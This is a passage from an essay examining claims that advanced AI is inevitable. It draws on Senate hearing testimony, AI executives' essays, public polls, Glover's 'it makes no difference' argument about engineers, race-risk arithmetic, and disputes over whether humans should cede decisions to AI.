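Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, grouping passages of up to six lines from 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses often said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI promotes American values. The same ideas recurred in the senators' remarks.

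William Dally of Nvidia told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Altman contrasted giving society time to get used to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that Altman left out the option of not building it.

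These remarks make different claims. Dally's reasons, that algorithms are public and that anyone can send software around the world in a moment, support the weak thesis. Blumenthal made a forecast about a pause, which can be right even if a pause is possible. Leach acknowledges that Altman didn't explicitly call AI inevitable.

The transcripts can't establish Leach's conclusion that belief in inevitability directly affected how the senators saw their own role. Blumenthal may have doubted there would be a pause simply because he knew how few colleagues wanted one. He also compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers, which sounds more like a complaint about missing rules than a case against having them. To find out whether the testimony changed anyone's mind, a researcher would need to know what the senators thought beforehand, or compare them with senators who didn't hear it.

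Leach also points out that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable yet so fragile that strict rules might halt its progress. The two positions are compatible if AI is inevitable for the world but American leadership isn't, and Dally did speak of preserving the American lead. But a witness who means this should make the argument about leadership openly, because "the genie is out of the bottle" doesn't support it.

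*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, two essays that AI company leaders wrote for the public in the autumn of 2024. Barkett argues that both present advanced AI as the next stage of a long history instead of the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman, for example, goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the coming Intelligence Age. A reader of this story may never consider that AI could develop more slowly or under different institutions.

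Barkett's reading of Altman's sequence of ages is persuasive, though Altman also lists "human will" among the things that pave the way. The reading of Amodei is less persuasive, because the passage Barkett relies on most is about democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei hedges it with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Someone can believe that history tends toward democracy without believing that nobody can stop AI. Barkett also says the study examines how the essays work, not whether they persuade anyone.

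Many Americans are unhappy with the pace of AI, whatever they have heard about its inevitability. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The majority included both Democrats and Republicans. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

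These polls are evidence of public support for regulation, but they don't measure the effect of believing in inevitability. A person can think AI is moving too fast and also think nobody can slow it down. Even if people who considered AI inevitable supported regulation less, the belief might not be the cause. Some may oppose regulation for other reasons and find inevitability a convenient argument.

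An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either that nobody can stop AI or that its future depends on political choices, then ask both groups about specific laws. The questions would have to distinguish a ban on building superintelligence from rules on how banks or schools use AI, since a reader who gave up on a ban might support the other rules more strongly. The hearings, essays and polls make it plausible that talk of inevitability weakens support for limits on AI, but they don't show how large any effect is.

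### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

The belief can also affect the people who build AI. An engineer who fears superintelligence may still take a job developing it, reasoning as follows:

1. If I turn down this job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do the same work, just as quickly and just as safely.
3. So it makes no difference to the world whether I take it.
4. An act that makes no difference to the world is not wrong.

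Glover (2003) examines this argument in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper the philosopher first published in English in 1975. His example is a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't develop chemical and biological weapons but takes a job developing them, on the grounds that someone else would take it if he didn't. Glover observes that if this excuse works for the scientist, it will work for almost any wrong. Someone can always be found to work as a hired killer, yet few people would accept this as a defense of the killer who takes the job.

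Anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to refute. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem: if enough people do something, the results are bad, but it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does it.

The first step is truer for some speakers than for others. A large AI company can probably replace an ordinary engineer within months. But Drago reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and, after he refused, reportedly had to add another $500 million before he accepted. A company doesn't pay that much for someone it could easily replace. Meta may have been paying to get ahead of its competitors, in which case the researcher could have more effect on which company builds superintelligence first than on whether anyone builds it. Even so, the people whose work matters most have the weakest claim to be replaceable.

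Glover doesn't think asking "What if everyone did that?" answers the engineer, because a full description of the act has to include the circumstances. The engineer is taking a job that an equally good engineer would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, the result would be the same. But engineers could refuse together, as the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria tried to arrange in their field. If most of the qualified people did so, there may be no one to replace them.

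### Small differences in timing

The second step fails if the replacement is slightly slower or less skilled. The engineer may answer that the difference is too small to matter. Glover replies with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one person's meal. A week later they return with moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the words quoted by Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), but the villagers have again lost their entire lunch.

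Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, people should count their share of it and not treat it as zero. Teaching notes from Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) call this the principle of divisibility. In Glover's example of bandits who steal villagers' lunches, each bandit took a hundred beans, so each is responsible for the equivalent of one lunch.

Glover treats elections differently, because a candidate either wins or loses, so a vote that doesn't decide the result has no effect beyond perhaps encouraging other supporters. AI development resembles both cases. Whether anyone ever builds superintelligence is a yes-or-no question, and one engineer will almost certainly not decide it. But the timing is a matter of degree, and each engineer's work affects it slightly.

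Suppose 5,000 people would take five years to build superintelligence, and their progress is proportional to their number. If one of them leaves and nobody takes the job, superintelligence arrives about nine hours later. If the company finds a replacement who is 90% as productive, the delay is a little under an hour.

A nine-hour delay is short, but it affects everyone in the world. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the delay gives them an expected total of about 800,000 more years of life. A person who expects superintelligence to cure the major diseases can do a similar calculation and conclude that many people would die because of the delay. So the engineer's choice makes a difference, but whether the choice is good or bad depends on what superintelligence would do.

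Turning down the job also has effects unrelated to timing. Glover's scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, and his refusal might make colleagues think less of weapons work. He could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If others followed his example, the effect could grow, in what Glover calls a spiral. But for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, these effects might not outweigh the need for a salary, and Glover admits that the calculation will sometimes favor taking the job.

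Governments can have similar reasons to refuse. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union did not follow. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, the biologist Matthew Meselson still defends the decision, arguing that a country with such a program would be in no position to ask others to stop. "The only way to outlaw something is to not do it yourself," he said. But giving up the weapons clearly didn't guarantee that others would obey a ban.

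### Complicity

Some people reject the last step of the engineer's argument and think it is wrong to take part in a wrong, even one that would happen anyway. Glover names this idea after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him.

Glover is skeptical. He discusses a case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the visitor shoots one. A person who refuses in order to keep his hands clean lets nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover thinks people can admire the character of someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think the decision was mistaken.

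Joseph Weizenbaum, a pioneer of computer science, took the opposite view in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He recalled a university official who had defended an unpopular decision by asking what good a moral stand would have done. Weizenbaum answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself.

The engineer's situation is easier than the visitor's in one way, because turning down a job at an AI company doesn't lead to nineteen people being shot. If staying out does little or no harm, even someone who judges mostly by consequences can accept staying out on principle. The conflict becomes serious when staying out would make things worse, and some builders of AI believe it would.

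### "I would build it more safely"

A company can admit that superintelligence is dangerous and still argue for helping to build it, because less careful rivals will build it otherwise. This is a better defense than replaceability because the company claims that its involvement changes the outcome for the better.

Suppose a rival is certain to build superintelligence if the company stays out, and the rival's project would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. The company's own project would carry a 10% risk. If the company enters and wins with probability w, the overall risk is w times 10% plus (1 − w) times the rival's risk. But its entry may raise the rival's risk by making the rival hurry, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where extra teams made a disaster more likely.

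| Company's chance of winning | Rival's risk after the company enters | Overall risk | Better than the 20% from staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| 50% | 32% | 21% | No |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | Yes |
| 20% | 25% | 22% | No |

With these numbers, the defense succeeds if the rival would have been just as careless without the competition, and fails if competition makes it much more careless. A company that is unlikely to win has to be especially careful not to speed up the others, because one of them will probably build the system.

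The defense also depends on the rival being certain to build superintelligence. If there were a 30% chance that nobody else would build it, staying out would carry a risk of only 14%, lower than any figure in the table. So the defense relies on the strong thesis, or something close to it. A company that uses this defense should welcome an enforceable limit on everyone, because the limit would remove its stated reason for building. If the company opposes such a limit, its real reason is probably something else.

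O'Sullivan considers the defense self-serving. If every company points to others who might be less careful, all of them go faster. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-focused company, and he calls its caution "elaborate safety theatre". That verdict is too sweeping, because he offers little evidence about Anthropic's safety work. But the companies can't all be safer than their rivals, and each is a poor judge of its own case. Outsiders need to be able to check what a company does, including whether it would delay a profitable model because of a safety problem.

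### "It will happen" and "it should happen"

A person can believe that something will happen and that it would be terrible. In *The inevitability fetish*, an essay published under the name jodi7768, the political theorist Jodi Dean separates three claims that often appear together in talk about AI: that people can't stop it, that they shouldn't, and that they should extend it as fast as they can. Dean contrasts this with how people treat death. Nobody can avoid it, but doctors still try to postpone it, and hardly anyone concludes that people should bring it about as fast as possible.

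Barnett and colleagues argue in one section of their manifesto that full automation is inevitable and in another that it is desirable, because it could bring great wealth, longer lives for billions of people and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it.

If timing is the only choice left, the case for haste depends entirely on whether automation is desirable. The manifesto predicts that the benefits will "likely far exceed the costs" but says very little about those costs. A reader who accepts everything the manifesto says about inevitability could still want to wait if they think an extra decade would make the technology much safer.

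The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, points out that Barnett's views seem to have changed. In 2023 Barnett discussed an AI scenario he thought would be very bad and suggested that people might avoid it, for instance by using AI to forecast and coordinate better. By 2025 he and his co-authors were calling full automation inevitable and good. Kulveit acknowledges that he missed much of what Barnett wrote in between. People may change their minds for good reasons, but the manifesto would be stronger if it answered his earlier arguments against inevitability.

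In November 2026, the difference between "will" and "should" became part of a public dispute. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

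Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's denial is about what he wants. He and his employees could still expect people to hand over power, since a person can expect something and oppose it. Altman's and Wang's statements don't show that people will stay in charge. Amodei's car example is useful because a passenger can let a machine make life-critical driving decisions without giving it any power over laws. A forecast that people will "hand decisions to AI" is too vague to judge until the speaker says which decisions, and whether people could take them back.

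### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

Dean thinks technology leaders call AI inevitable because they need investors' money. Without that money they couldn't build it, so its arrival would be less certain. O'Sullivan adds a political motive, writing that these leaders mean "you can't stop us" when they say nobody can stop progress.

L. M. Sacasas, a writer on technology and culture, argues in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* that some people who are sure everyone will adopt AI use their money and power to impose it instead of waiting for it to happen. His examples include Ohio State University, which requires students to use AI, and Purdue University, which made "AI competency" a graduation requirement. Once AI is everywhere, it looks as if nobody could have refused it.

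Sacasas quotes Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability a "powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves its believers of responsibility. But Sacasas accepts that responsibility is unequal. A student who has to use a chatbot to graduate has much less choice than the officials who made the rule or the executives who sell the product.

None of this makes the strong thesis false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, but the drug may still work. If technology leaders would call AI inevitable whether or not it was, their claim is not evidence either way, and a listener has to examine their arguments. Some people who make the prediction have nothing to sell, and Dean complains that even people on the political left accept it. Critics have interests too, since a writer can build a career on opposing the technology industry.

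Drago notices that people who call an outcome certain often work hard to bring it about. Marx considered revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to encourage it. Calvin taught that God had already decided whom to save but preached constantly. Barnett and colleagues end their manifesto by inviting readers to join Mechanize as software engineers and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago argues that if they truly believed in inevitability, they wouldn't need to do anything.

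Mechanize's job advertisement doesn't contradict its manifesto. Chrysippus could have argued that automation may be inevitable and still come about through the work of engineers. Barnett and colleagues can also say that they are recruiting to make it come sooner, which fits their claim that only the timing is open. But if engineers can bring full automation forward by joining Mechanize, they can also delay it by turning the company down.
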